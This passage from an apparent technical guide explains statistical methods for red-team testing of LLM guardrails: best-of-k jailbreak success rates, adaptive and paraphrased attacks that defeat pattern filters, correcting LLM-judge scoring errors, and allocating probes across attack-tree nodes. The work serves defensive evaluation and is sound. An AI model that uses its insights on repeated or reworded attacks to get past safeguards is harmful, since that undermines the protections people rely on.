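Even weak correlations add up in large groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a test with 14 subject categories, averaging about 859 questions each. The median correlation within a category was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, and for one pair it was 31.5. A guardrail test with hundreds of payloads from each of a few families could have the same problem if the tester wants to generalise to new families. Resampling whole families would account for the correlation, but this method is unreliable with only a few families.

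Paraphrases are still useful for testing whether a guardrail recognises an attack or only its wording. A tester interested in both questions can draw many templates, write two or three paraphrases of each, and resample by template.

### Attackers who try again

A bypass rate describes one attempt, but an attacker can usually make more. The success rate at *k* attempts is the share of attack goals achieved at least once when each is tried *k* times. A goal is something the attacker wants to happen, such as the email assistant forwarding a particular attachment. Each attempt may use the same payload or a new one.

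The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives this rate if every goal has the same probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt. At *p* = 15%, 80% of goals would succeed within ten attempts. If the guardrail instead always misses the same 15% of goals and always blocks the rest, the success rate stays at 15% however often the attacker tries. Most guardrails probably fall between these extremes.

The beta-binomial model allows for this. It assumes that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. Their average is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and the correlation between attempts at the same goal is *r* = 1/(*α* + *β* + 1). The success rate at *k* attempts is

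1 − [*β*/(*α* + *β*)] · [(*β* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1)] · … · [(*β* + *k* − 1)/(*α* + *β* + *k* − 1)]

Each bracket is the probability that the guardrail blocks the next attempt at a goal after blocking all the earlier ones. The brackets get closer to 1 because attempts at the easy goals succeed early, leaving the hard ones. With an average of 15% and *r* = 0.5, *α* is 0.15 and *β* is 0.85, so the first bracket is 0.85 and the tenth is 0.985.

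| Attempts per goal | Same 15% for every goal | Beta-binomial, average 15%, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 80% | 37% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 68% |

Applying the simple formula to the average rate therefore overstates a persistent attacker's success whenever goals differ in difficulty. Two guardrails with the same bypass rate can also offer very different protection against repeated attempts, so a single-attempt test can't rank them on that protection.

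### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Directly measuring the success rate at 1,000 attempts takes a very large number of probes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER for predicting that rate from a smaller test.

The tester first makes *n* attempts at every goal and counts the successes. Under the beta-binomial model, the probability of *x* successes at one goal is

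P(*x*) = [*n*! / (*x*! (*n* − *x*)!)] · B(*x* + *α*, *n* − *x* + *β*) / B(*α*, *β*)

where B is the beta function, which standard software computes. A program then finds the *α* and *β* that make the observed counts most probable. For large *k*, the share of goals that have not yet succeeded shrinks in proportion to *k* to the power −*α*. If S(*n*) is the success rate observed at *n* attempts, the prediction for *k* attempts is

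S(*k*) = 1 − [1 − S(*n*)] · (*n*/*k*)^*α*

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 200 goals. At least one attempt succeeds for 110 goals, or 55%, and the fitted *α* is 0.15. With 1,000 attempts per goal, the share of goals without a success should fall from 45% to 0.45 × (100/1,000)^0.15 = 0.45 × 0.708 = 32%, so the predicted success rate is 68%.

A more obvious method is to apply 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ to each goal's observed rate and average over the goals. In this example, it predicts a success rate of only 55%. Any goal with at least one success in 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed in 1,000, but the method treats every goal with no successes as impossible. Some of those goals probably have a success rate too low to show up in 100 attempts.

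Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack, two models and two LLM classifiers as oracles. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to find the actual success rates, then predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts from random subsets of 100. Over the 12 combinations, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but its abstract and results table give 1.66.) SABER's largest error was 6.05 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%. Nine of SABER's 12 predictions were too low, so someone who uses it for a safety decision should allow for a higher rate than it predicts.

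The test also compared ways to divide the attempts between different requests and repeats of the same request. With about 8,000 attempts, trying 40 requests 200 times each gave an average error of 2.27 points, and trying 159 requests 50 times each gave 2.15 points. With about 800 attempts, trying 80 requests ten times each did best, with an error of 2.98 points, compared with 3.42 points for 159 requests tried five times each. Using more requests helps, but the method needs enough attempts at each one to estimate how much they differ.

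SABER depends on several assumptions:

- The goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution. In the authors' own checks, the data were consistent with this in nine of the 12 combinations.
- Attempts at the same goal are independent and equally likely to succeed. This fails if the attacker learns from earlier attempts or the system locks the attacker out.
- Every goal can succeed eventually. A beta distribution gives no goal a probability of exactly zero, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. If an allowlist makes some goals impossible, the actual rate levels off below that.

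Feng and colleagues give a version of the model in which a separate share of goals is impossible. That share is hard to estimate because 100 failed attempts look the same whether the goal is impossible or can be reached once in 100,000 tries.

The proposed confidence interval for this prediction covers only the uncertainty in *α*. If the standard error of *α* in the example were 0.02, the interval would run from 65% to 71%. But it treats the observed 55% as exact, and that figure has its own margin of error of about 7 points when applied to goals beyond the 200 tested. Resampling whole goals and repeating the full calculation each time would include both sources of uncertainty. Microsoft's page for the paper offers a free Python package that fits the model.

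A fitted curve may also apply to only one kind of attack. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that when the attack was weak compared with the model's safety training, the share of requests with no success after *k* attempts usually fell slowly, as a power of *k*. When a strong attack was used against a weaker model, that share fell exponentially. Their explanation is that some requests are almost perfectly safe under a weak attack, whereas a strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of success.

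That minimum can make a large difference. In the example with 200 goals, suppose a stronger attack had the same 55% success rate at 100 attempts but at least a 0.1% chance of success on every attempt at every goal. After 900 more attempts, at most 0.45 × 0.999⁹⁰⁰ = 18% of goals would remain without a success. The success rate would be at least 82%, compared with the 68% SABER predicted.

### Attackers who adapt

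All these calculations assume that the attacker's attempts resemble the tester's. A tester draws payloads at random and reports the average, but an attacker can see which attempts failed and change the next one. If a fixed classifier always misses the same 15 payloads in a collection of 100, an attacker who tries them in random order will find one after about six attempts on average. The attacker can then reuse that payload and get through every time, even though the bypass rate for the collection is still 15%.

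The attacker can also go beyond the collection by rewording its payloads. Maiorano tested a filter that compares requests with eight fixed patterns. In the original tests, it blocked every jailbreak and every attempt to extract the system's hidden instructions. After an LLM reworded the payloads in a larger set of 60 templates, the share blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for extraction attempts. Limits on the number and size of requests showed no such drop, since they don't depend on wording.

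This is a small experiment by one researcher on simulated systems, and a trained classifier may cope better with rewording than eight patterns do. But the LLM wrote all the paraphrases before the test, without feedback from the filter. A real attacker who could see which ones failed would have an advantage that the experiment didn't measure.

More probes from the same collection make the estimate for that collection more precise, but an attacker can choose a payload whose chance of getting through is far above the average, or write one that the collection lacks. An upper bound from a fixed set of payloads is therefore not an upper bound on how often an attacker who adapts will succeed.

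Testers can measure adaptation by letting people or programs adjust their attacks on the guardrail as they go. Attempts within such a campaign depend on one another, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur shows that a few campaigns can provide strong evidence if they distinguish good systems from poor ones. In a made-up example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of poor systems and 10% of good ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is good by nine. Equally strong evidence from a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a guardrail failure, if the choice is between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against good and poor systems provides no evidence.

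The usual formulas work for campaigns if the tester counts campaigns instead of probes. If 20 testers work independently for a day each and none gets past the guardrail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a similar tester would succeed in a day is about 14%. That bound doesn't cover a more skilled attacker or one with a month to try.

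## Correcting for errors in the scoring

The calculations so far treat every verdict from the oracle as correct. But an oracle can report a bypass when the guardrail blocked the attack (a false positive) or miss a real bypass (a false negative). Both errors bias the measured bypass rate, and sending more probes does not remove the bias.

### How scoring errors shift the rate

Let Se, the oracle's sensitivity, be the share of true bypasses that it catches. Let Sp, its specificity, be the share of blocked probes that it scores correctly. If the true bypass rate is *p*, the test will on average report

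observed rate = *p* · Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)

The first term is the bypasses that the oracle catches, and the second is the blocked probes that it wrongly reports as bypasses.

Suppose the true rate is 1%, Se is 90% and Sp is 98%. In 10,000 probes, 100 get through, and the oracle flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 blocked probes, or 198. That makes 288 reported bypasses, so the observed rate is about 2.9%. Only 31% of the reported bypasses are real, because there are 99 blocked probes for every true bypass. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for this share, *p* · Se divided by the observed rate.

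| True bypass rate | Reported rate | Share of reported bypasses that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 15% | 15.2% | 89% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 98% |

The reported rate is too high when bypasses are rare and too low when they are common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false positives and missed bypasses cancel at a true rate of (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 16.7% for this oracle. At the goal-lock classifier's hypothetical rate of 15%, the reported rate would be almost right, although one in nine reported bypasses would be false.

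When scoring errors bias the reported bypass rate, a larger test only narrows the interval around that biased rate. With a true rate of 1% and 300 probes, the 95% Wilson interval would contain the true rate only about a quarter of the time. With 288 reported bypasses in 10,000 probes, the interval runs from 2.6% to 3.2%, well above the true 1%.

Scoring errors also affect tests that allow no bypass. A perfect guardrail would pass a 59-probe test only 30% of the time with this oracle, which wrongly scores 2% of blocks as bypasses. The tester can prevent this by checking every reported bypass by hand. Missed bypasses make a guardrail look safer than it is. If the oracle catches 90% of bypasses, 59 probes with none reported give an upper bound of 5.5% instead of 5%, and the tester needs 66 probes to bring the bound below 5%.

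### How much the choice of oracle matters

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, and collected 100 answers to each at a temperature of 0.8. They scored the answers with three automatic methods and also estimated the success rate by hand.

| Scoring method | What counts as a success | Requests with at least one success |
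|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The answer contains no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The answer's risk score is above 0.5 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions | The answer doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | 50% |
| Hand check | One author judges it a success | About 42% |

These are success rates at 100 attempts, so one false positive among 100 answers can make a request count as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an oracle with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors would wrongly report 39.5% of goals as successes after 50 attempts each. After 100 attempts, the figure would be 63%. An oracle that is accurate enough for single probes can therefore be useless for measuring success over many attempts.

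The hand check was informal, and with 50 requests its 95% interval runs from 29% to 56%. The methods also define success differently, so not every disagreement is an error, but some clearly are. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, keyword matching counted 96.0% of cases as successes and Qwen3 counted 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted these as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

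Security scanners often use rules of this kind. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested Garak, an open-source scanner that sends attacks to a model and reports how many succeed. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and scored the responses twice, once with Garak's own evaluators, most of which are rule-based, and once with the LLM Grok-4.1. The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those.

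To estimate which labels were right, Erez and colleagues used a third scorer, GPT-5.2, as the reference. In the 22 categories, Garak's evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 89%. These figures measure agreement with another LLM, which may share some of Grok's mistakes. On 200 responses that one of the authors also labelled, GPT-5.2 matched the human label 93% of the time, with ten false positives and four false negatives. That is accurate enough to show that many of Garak's labels were wrong, but a 7% error rate would be too high for measuring a bypass rate of 1%.

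An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four automated jailbreak methods on five open models, with two versions of Llama Guard as judges. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge found the response harmful every time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. With the judge's temperature at zero, the number of verdicts made no difference. Raising the temperature to 1.0 lowered the success rate with ten verdicts by 15 to 54 points, in the most extreme case from 86% to 32%.

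Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates how often attacks succeed. Their data show that the verdicts are unstable, but not which rate is correct, because they report no human labels. Requiring unanimity can only lower the number of attacks counted as successful. A judge that recognises a harmful response 90% of the time would, if its verdicts were independent, return ten correct verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. The rule therefore removes false positives but adds many false negatives. Monteuuis and colleagues also describe the 54-point change inconsistently, as an inflation of the success rate in the introduction and as a fall in the results section.

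The test may also have been small. The main text mentions 10 prompts, although an appendix gives 1,000. With 10 prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points, and an observed rate of 80% has a 95% interval from 49% to 94%.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate. Combining several judges may not help much either. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three LLMs agreed with their reference 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than the best of the three did alone.

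### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If Se and Sp are known, the tester can solve the formula for the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88 = 1%.

The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, measures how well the oracle separates bypasses from blocks. It is 1 for a perfect oracle and 0 for one that is as likely to label a block as a bypass as it is to label a real bypass correctly, in which case no correction is possible. Dividing by *J* also magnifies any error in the numerator, slightly at *J* = 0.88 but tenfold at *J* = 0.1.

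*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, the corrected rate is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

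The corrected rate can also be negative. If the oracle wrongly reports 2% of blocks as bypasses and the measured bypass rate is 1.5%, the formula gives −0.6%. This can happen by chance or because the value of Sp is wrong. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are common. The usual remedy is to report zero, but the tester should also check whether the oracle's false positive rate is lower in this test than it was during calibration.

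### Calibrating the oracle by hand

To estimate Se and Sp, people score a calibration set of probes without seeing the oracle's verdicts, and the tester compares their scores with the oracle's. Suppose the oracle reports 86 bypasses in 3,000 probes, and in the calibration set it correctly scores 294 of 300 true blocks and 18 of 20 true bypasses. The corrected bypass rate is 1.0%, but its interval depends on how the tester treats the calibration results.

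| Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| No correction | 2.3% to 3.5% |
| Correction that treats Se and Sp as exact | 0.4% to 1.7% |
| Correction that includes the uncertainty in Se and Sp | 0% to 2.8% |

The last interval uses a formula that Lee and colleagues recommend. Its core is the variance of the corrected rate:

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *p*² · Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

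Here *q* is the observed rate in *n* probes, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of true blocks and true bypasses in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary results to each count, as in the Agresti–Coull interval. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that Rogan and Gladen's own interval, which lacks such an adjustment, performs poorly.

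In this example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from checking only 300 blocks. Unlimited probes would reduce the margin of error only from 2.1 to 2.0 percentage points, while checking 3,000 blocks would reduce it to 0.9. At low bypass rates, a small error in Sp changes the corrected rate far more than a large one in Se. If Se were really 70% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.3%, but if Sp were 97% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would fall below zero.

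Most of the checking should therefore go to blocks. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best ratio of blocks to bypasses:

*m*₀/*m*₁ = (1/*q* − 1) · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

For the oracle in the first example, this rule gives about 15 blocks for every bypass. Minimising the variance directly gives about 46; the two ratios differ because the rule uses the observed rate in place of the true one. Both ratios lead to nearly the same result, but checking equal numbers of blocks and bypasses would make the calibration part of the margin almost 40% wider. Since Se and Sp are unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten examples of each kind.

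A bootstrap can also include the uncertainty in Se and Sp. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In calibration, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The sample was fairly small, and three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%. The study resampled whole papers, drew new values of Se and Sp from binomial distributions, applied the correction, and repeated this 10,000 times. A guardrail tester can do the same, resampling whole payloads instead of papers.

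### Why checking reported bypasses is not enough

Many testers check only the bypasses that the oracle reports, which removes false positives and is often worth doing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful (the paper gives 22% as the harmless share). The researchers then multiplied reported success rates by the share of reported successes that were real.

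That correction still leaves out the bypasses the oracle missed. In the first example, people would confirm 90 of the 288 reported bypasses, giving a rate of 0.9% instead of the true 1%. If the oracle caught only half of all bypasses, the same method would give 0.5%. The checked cases cannot be used to estimate Se, because the oracle flagged all of them.

The paper argues that labelling the other responses would use up the budget and reveal few errors, because nearly all of them are harmless. Because such errors are rare, it is also hard to rule out missed bypasses. In the first example, the 9,712 reported blocks include ten real bypasses. A random check of 200 blocks would find at least one of them about 19% of the time. If it found none, as many as 1.5% of the reported blocks could still be missed bypasses, and the true bypass rate could be as high as 2.3%.

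To estimate Se, a tester needs true bypasses that people found independently of the oracle. At a bypass rate of 1%, people would have to check about 2,000 randomly sampled probes to find 20. The tester can collect successful attacks faster by running them with the guardrail switched off and having people score the results. This works only if the oracle detects those successes as reliably as the ones that get past the guardrail.

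### When people should score the probes themselves

People who have to check hundreds of probes anyway could estimate the bypass rate directly from those probes. Lee and colleagues find that the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than human scoring alone only when the oracle is accurate enough and the true rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. For the oracle with Se = 90% and Sp = 98%, the true rate has to be above about 3%. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, none of the seven LLM judges they tested was accurate enough.

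*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recommends methods that use human labels both to correct the oracle and to estimate the bypass rate directly. In the simplest, prediction-powered inference, people and the oracle both score a random subset of the probes. If the oracle scores 3.0% of the subset as bypasses and people score 1.0% as bypasses, the tester subtracts 2 percentage points from the oracle's rate for the full test. A refinement, PPI++, gives the oracle's scores less weight when they are less accurate.

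For the same Se and Sp, the table shows how many probes people would have to check if the oracle could score an unlimited number.

| True rate and margin of error | Human scoring only | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, margin of 0.5 points | 1,522 | 4,029 | 1,105 |
| 15%, margin of 5 points | 196 | 60 | 46 |

PPI++ requires the checked subset to have the same expected bypass rate as the full test. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it remains valid without that condition, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI++ is therefore better when the tester can draw a random subset from the current test, and Rogan–Gladen is better when the calibration data come from elsewhere.

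Se and Sp may change when the guardrail changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When Fiedler applied the same Se and Sp to both, the corrected results put the more accurate model 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both intervals excluded zero. The judges were much better at scoring one model's answers than the other's. An update to a guardrail could likewise let through bypasses that are harder for the oracle to recognise, so the tester should calibrate the oracle separately for each version.

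### When a fixed rule avoids the problem

The tester can avoid most of this work by defining a bypass as an event that software records. For a guardrail tested by itself, the event is its "allow" decision. In an end-to-end test of the email assistant, it could be a call to the email tool with a recipient outside the company. A program that checks the complete log of tool calls for that event has Se and Sp of practically 100%, so the ordinary intervals apply without correction.

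A fixed rule has this advantage only if it checks the event itself. Keyword matching is also deterministic, but the absence of a refusal phrase is only indirect evidence that an attack worked. The Garak scanner's own evaluator matched the reference on 2% of responses in the "Misleading" category and on all responses in the category for antivirus and spam scanning.

The event also has to match the harm the organisation cares about. A rule that checks for emails to outside recipients will miss confidential text that the assistant posts to a public calendar. Placing a unique marker in the test document and searching all outgoing data for it would catch an exact copy, but not a summary. To detect summaries, the tester still needs a person or a calibrated LLM judge.

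## Dividing the probes between low-impact and high-impact nodes

A system with several guardrails usually has one test budget for all of them. The probes are better divided according to the harm a bypass at each node would cause and what the organisation has to decide. An equal split gives as many probes to a node where a bypass does little harm as to one where it could expose a company's files.

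### Choosing which nodes to test

Schneider selects nodes from the attack tree instead of testing all of them. He looks for:

- Convergence nodes, because one test covers every path that runs through them.
- Single points of failure, where one control is the only barrier on a path.
- Guardrails whose decisions vary, because they need repeated probes.
- Groups of steps that must all succeed before the attack can continue.
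- Pairs of controls that supposedly back each other up. The test should show whether the second catches what the first misses.
- Points where one component acts with another's authority, such as an agent that hands a task to a second agent.

He starts with convergence nodes and single points of failure. In the email assistant, he would test the retrieval filter at node 2 because several paths converge there, and the goal-lock at node 3 because its decisions vary. At node 5, he would test whether the allowlist and the human approval catch different failures. He doesn't include nodes 1 and 4.

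When several steps must all succeed, any control that holds blocks the path. A tester who wants to show that the path is closed would therefore do better to start with the control expected to be strongest. Schneider instead advises testing the weakest step, since the path is blocked if its control holds.

Schneider also uses labels from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Each technique is labelled feasible (shown in research), demonstrated (effective in a red-team exercise) or realized (seen in a real incident). Schneider prioritizes nodes exposed to realized techniques. The labels describe the evidence for an attack, so the tester still has to judge how much harm it would do.

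These criteria are a consultant's professional judgement. Schneider doesn't report an experiment that compares them with other ways of choosing nodes.

### Limits for different levels of impact

Schneider uses his rough figure of 30 to 50 probes only for low-impact nodes at the end of a branch. He recommends a full sample-size calculation for high-impact convergence nodes.

His example limits are a bypass rate under 5% for high-impact paths and under 15% for medium-impact ones. He calls these policy choices that depend on an organisation's appetite for risk, not industry norms. In a test that allows no bypass, the 5% limit requires roughly three times as many probes as the 15% limit.

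Schneider's limits apply to a whole path, so the limit at a single node can be higher. If later controls stop half of the attacks that get past a node, a 5% limit for the path allows a 10% bypass rate at the node. This calculation is valid only if the later controls stop half of those particular attacks, which may be harder to catch than average.

Whoever sets a limit should also state how many attempts they assume. Schneider points out that a 15% bypass rate may seem acceptable against a person who spends hours on each attempt, but not against software that tries thousands of variations overnight.

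### Weighting a node by harm

To divide the budget by impact, the tester needs a weight *w* for each node, which measures how much the expected harm rises with the node's bypass rate. For one path, it is

*w* = attacks that reach the node × loss if an attack succeeds × share that later controls let through

For a convergence node, the tester adds the values for all the paths through it. Suppose one attack reaches each node along each of its paths. The table gives weights for three hypothetical nodes, in thousands of dollars.

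| Node | Paths | Loss per successful attack | Share that later controls let through | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the end of a branch | 1 | $1,000 | 100% (no later controls) | 1 |
| B, on a medium-impact path | 1 | $10,000 | 30% | 3 |
| C, a convergence node | 3 | $20,000 | 20% | 12 |

If A, B and C have bypass rates of 20%, 15% and 5%, the total expected harm is 1 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.15 + 12 × 0.05 = 1.25, or $1,250. Node C contributes almost half of this even though it has the lowest bypass rate.

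This sum assumes that the three nodes are on different paths. When two tested nodes are on the same path, the expected harm depends on the product of their rates, so each node's weight depends on the other's rate. The tester can calculate the weights from the expected rates and update them as results come in. If a test showed that the controls after node C let through 40% of attacks instead of 20%, C's weight would double.

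Counting paths is only a rough substitute for counting attacks. If nearly all attacks arrive by email, two rarely used paths should add little to a node's weight.

### The allocation formula

The estimated harm is the sum of *w* times the observed bypass rate at each node. With *n* independent probes at a node, that node contributes *w*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to the variance of the sum. One more probe reduces this contribution by about *w*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*² and costs *c*. If the reduction per dollar is larger at one node than at another, moving money to the first node lowers the total variance. The best split is therefore the one where the reduction per dollar is the same at every node, which gives

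*n* proportional to *w* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*c*)

This is established sampling theory. Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, credits the formula for equal costs, known as Neyman allocation, to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Kadane (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, notes that other statisticians had reached the result before Neyman, the earliest in 1883. In a population survey, the weight is the size of each group, such as the number of people in a region.

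Suppose the tester has 1,000 probes for nodes A, B and C, and every probe costs the same. At the expected rates, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is 0.400, 0.357 and 0.218. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.400, 1.071 and 2.615, which add up to 4.087. Node C's share of the probes is 2.615/4.087, or 64%.

| Node | Weight | Expected rate | Probes | Margin of error | Margin with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
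| A | 1 | 20% | 98 | 7.9 points | 4.3 points |
| B | 3 | 15% | 262 | 4.3 points | 3.8 points |
| C | 12 | 5% | 640 | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |

The margin of error for the total harm is about $250 with this allocation and $310 with an equal split. An equal split would need 1,464 probes to reach the $250 margin.

Differences in cost change the allocation less than proportionally because the formula uses the square root of the cost. If each probe at node C cost four times as much because a person had to score it, the same budget would pay for 60 probes at A, 160 at B and 195 at C, and 78% of the money would still go to node C.

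### When the weights are wrong

The weights come from someone's estimate of losses and attack frequencies, not from sampling theory, and that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Small mistakes in the allocation raise the variance only slightly. Kadane describes the optimum as "quite flat", citing a standard textbook by William Cochran. Rounding the example to 150, 250 and 600 probes raises the variance by only 2%. If the tester sets C's weight at 6 or 24 instead of 12, the variance is 12% above the minimum. The allocation becomes worse than an equal split only when C's weight is wrong by a factor of about 3.7. Getting every weight wrong by the same factor doesn't change the allocation.

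Reversing the order of importance raises the variance far more. If the tester gave A a weight of 12 and C a weight of 1, node C would get 36 probes, and the variance would be about 12 times the minimum.

Wrong weights also bias the estimate of total harm. With a weight of 6 for node C, the estimate would average $950 instead of $1,250, however many probes the tester sent. The tester should therefore report the bypass rates separately from the harm estimate, so that others can apply their own weights.

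### Probe counts set by a tool

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) used Garak, the open-source scanner, to test a system that answers questions from a collection of documents against five types of attack. Garak's defaults determined the number of probes for each type, so the counts didn't reflect the impact of each attack.

The study used a 2024 IBM report on the cost of data breaches to estimate losses. It gave each attack type a triangular distribution with a minimum, most likely and maximum loss, so the average loss is the mean of those three values. The last column below divides the study's 915 probes in proportion to average loss, which is the Neyman allocation if the expected bypass rate and the cost per probe are the same for every attack type.

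| Attack type | Average loss | Probes in the study | Probes in proportion to loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of personal data | $185,000 | 50 | 482 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved documents | $73,667 | 160 | 192 |
| Direct prompt injection | $53,667 | 500 | 140 |
| Prompts written by an attacking model | $35,167 | 25 | 92 |
| Repetition of text supplied by the attacker | $3,700 | 180 | 10 |

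Only 50 probes tested the most expensive type of failure. With an access control that made the personal data unreachable, none of those 50 probes succeeded, and neither did any of the 500 prompt injections. Moulton and colleagues used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of success as (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *x* successes in *n* probes. It gives 1.9% after no successes in 50 probes and 0.2% after none in 500.

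The resulting expected losses were $3,157 for leaks and $94 for prompt injections, a ratio of about 34. The higher cost of a leak accounts for a factor of 3.4, and the smaller number of leak probes accounts for the other factor of ten. If 500 leak probes had been run and all had failed, the expected loss would have been about $370. Most of the $3,157 therefore reflects the small size of the test, though a reader could mistake it for evidence of a remaining weakness.

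### Allocating by decision

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of total harm, but the organisation may only need to decide whether to accept or replace each guardrail. More probes can't help with that decision if every plausible result would lead to the same choice. For example, if 30 of the first 40 probes get through, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 60% to 86%. If the limit is 15%, the guardrail needs fixing whatever the exact rate is. More probes also can't help if the organisation has already decided to replace the guardrail for other reasons.

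In research on sequential sampling, the thresholding bandit problem is the task of sorting unknown averages into those above and below a limit. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) compares it to an exam, where each candidate has to reach a fixed mark, rather than a contest, where only the best few are chosen.

The chance of a wrong decision at a node depends on how many standard errors separate its bypass rate *p* from its limit *L*. The square of that number is *n*(*p* − *L*)²/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. An analysis in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) maximises the smallest value of a similar expression, so that the hardest decision is as reliable as possible. For a fixed budget, the smallest value is largest when the values are equal at all nodes, which gives

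*n* proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − *L*)²

Suppose the organisation has set limits of 40%, 20% and 10% at nodes A, B and C.

| Node | Expected rate | Limit | Probes by Neyman allocation | Probes by distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 98 | 54 |
| B | 15% | 20% | 262 | 689 |
| C | 5% | 10% | 640 | 257 |

The two rules differ most on nodes B and C. Node B has a moderate weight, but its bypass rate may be above or below its limit. With the 262 probes from the Neyman allocation, it would pass a test against its limit only about 65% of the time, even if its true rate were 15%. Node C has a high weight, but its expected rate is half its limit, so fewer probes are enough.

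If a node has a poor guardrail, with an expected rate of 50% against a limit of 15%, Neyman allocation would give it many probes because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%, but the decision rule would give it very few.

With 1,000 probes, the tester can largely satisfy both rules. Testing each guardrail at 95% confidence, with an 80% chance of passing if its rate is as expected, takes about 35 probes at A, 370 at B and 180 at C. If the tester sends the remaining 415 to C, the variance of the total harm is only 15% above the minimum.

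The decision rule treats a wrong decision at A as seriously as one at C. The tester can correct for this by requiring more confidence where the impact is higher. Raising the confidence level at C from 95% to 99% increases the number of probes there from about 180 to 310.

The rule also gives almost the whole budget to any node whose rate is very close to its limit. If B's limit were 16% instead of 20%, B would get 98% of the probes, and even that would not be enough for a reliable decision. *LinearAPT* (2024) allows a tolerance on each side of the limit, and a wrong answer within it doesn't count as an error. With a tolerance of 2 points, accepting a guardrail with a rate of 17% would be fine. A tolerance makes sense when one more percentage point adds little harm, but its width is a policy choice, like the limit.

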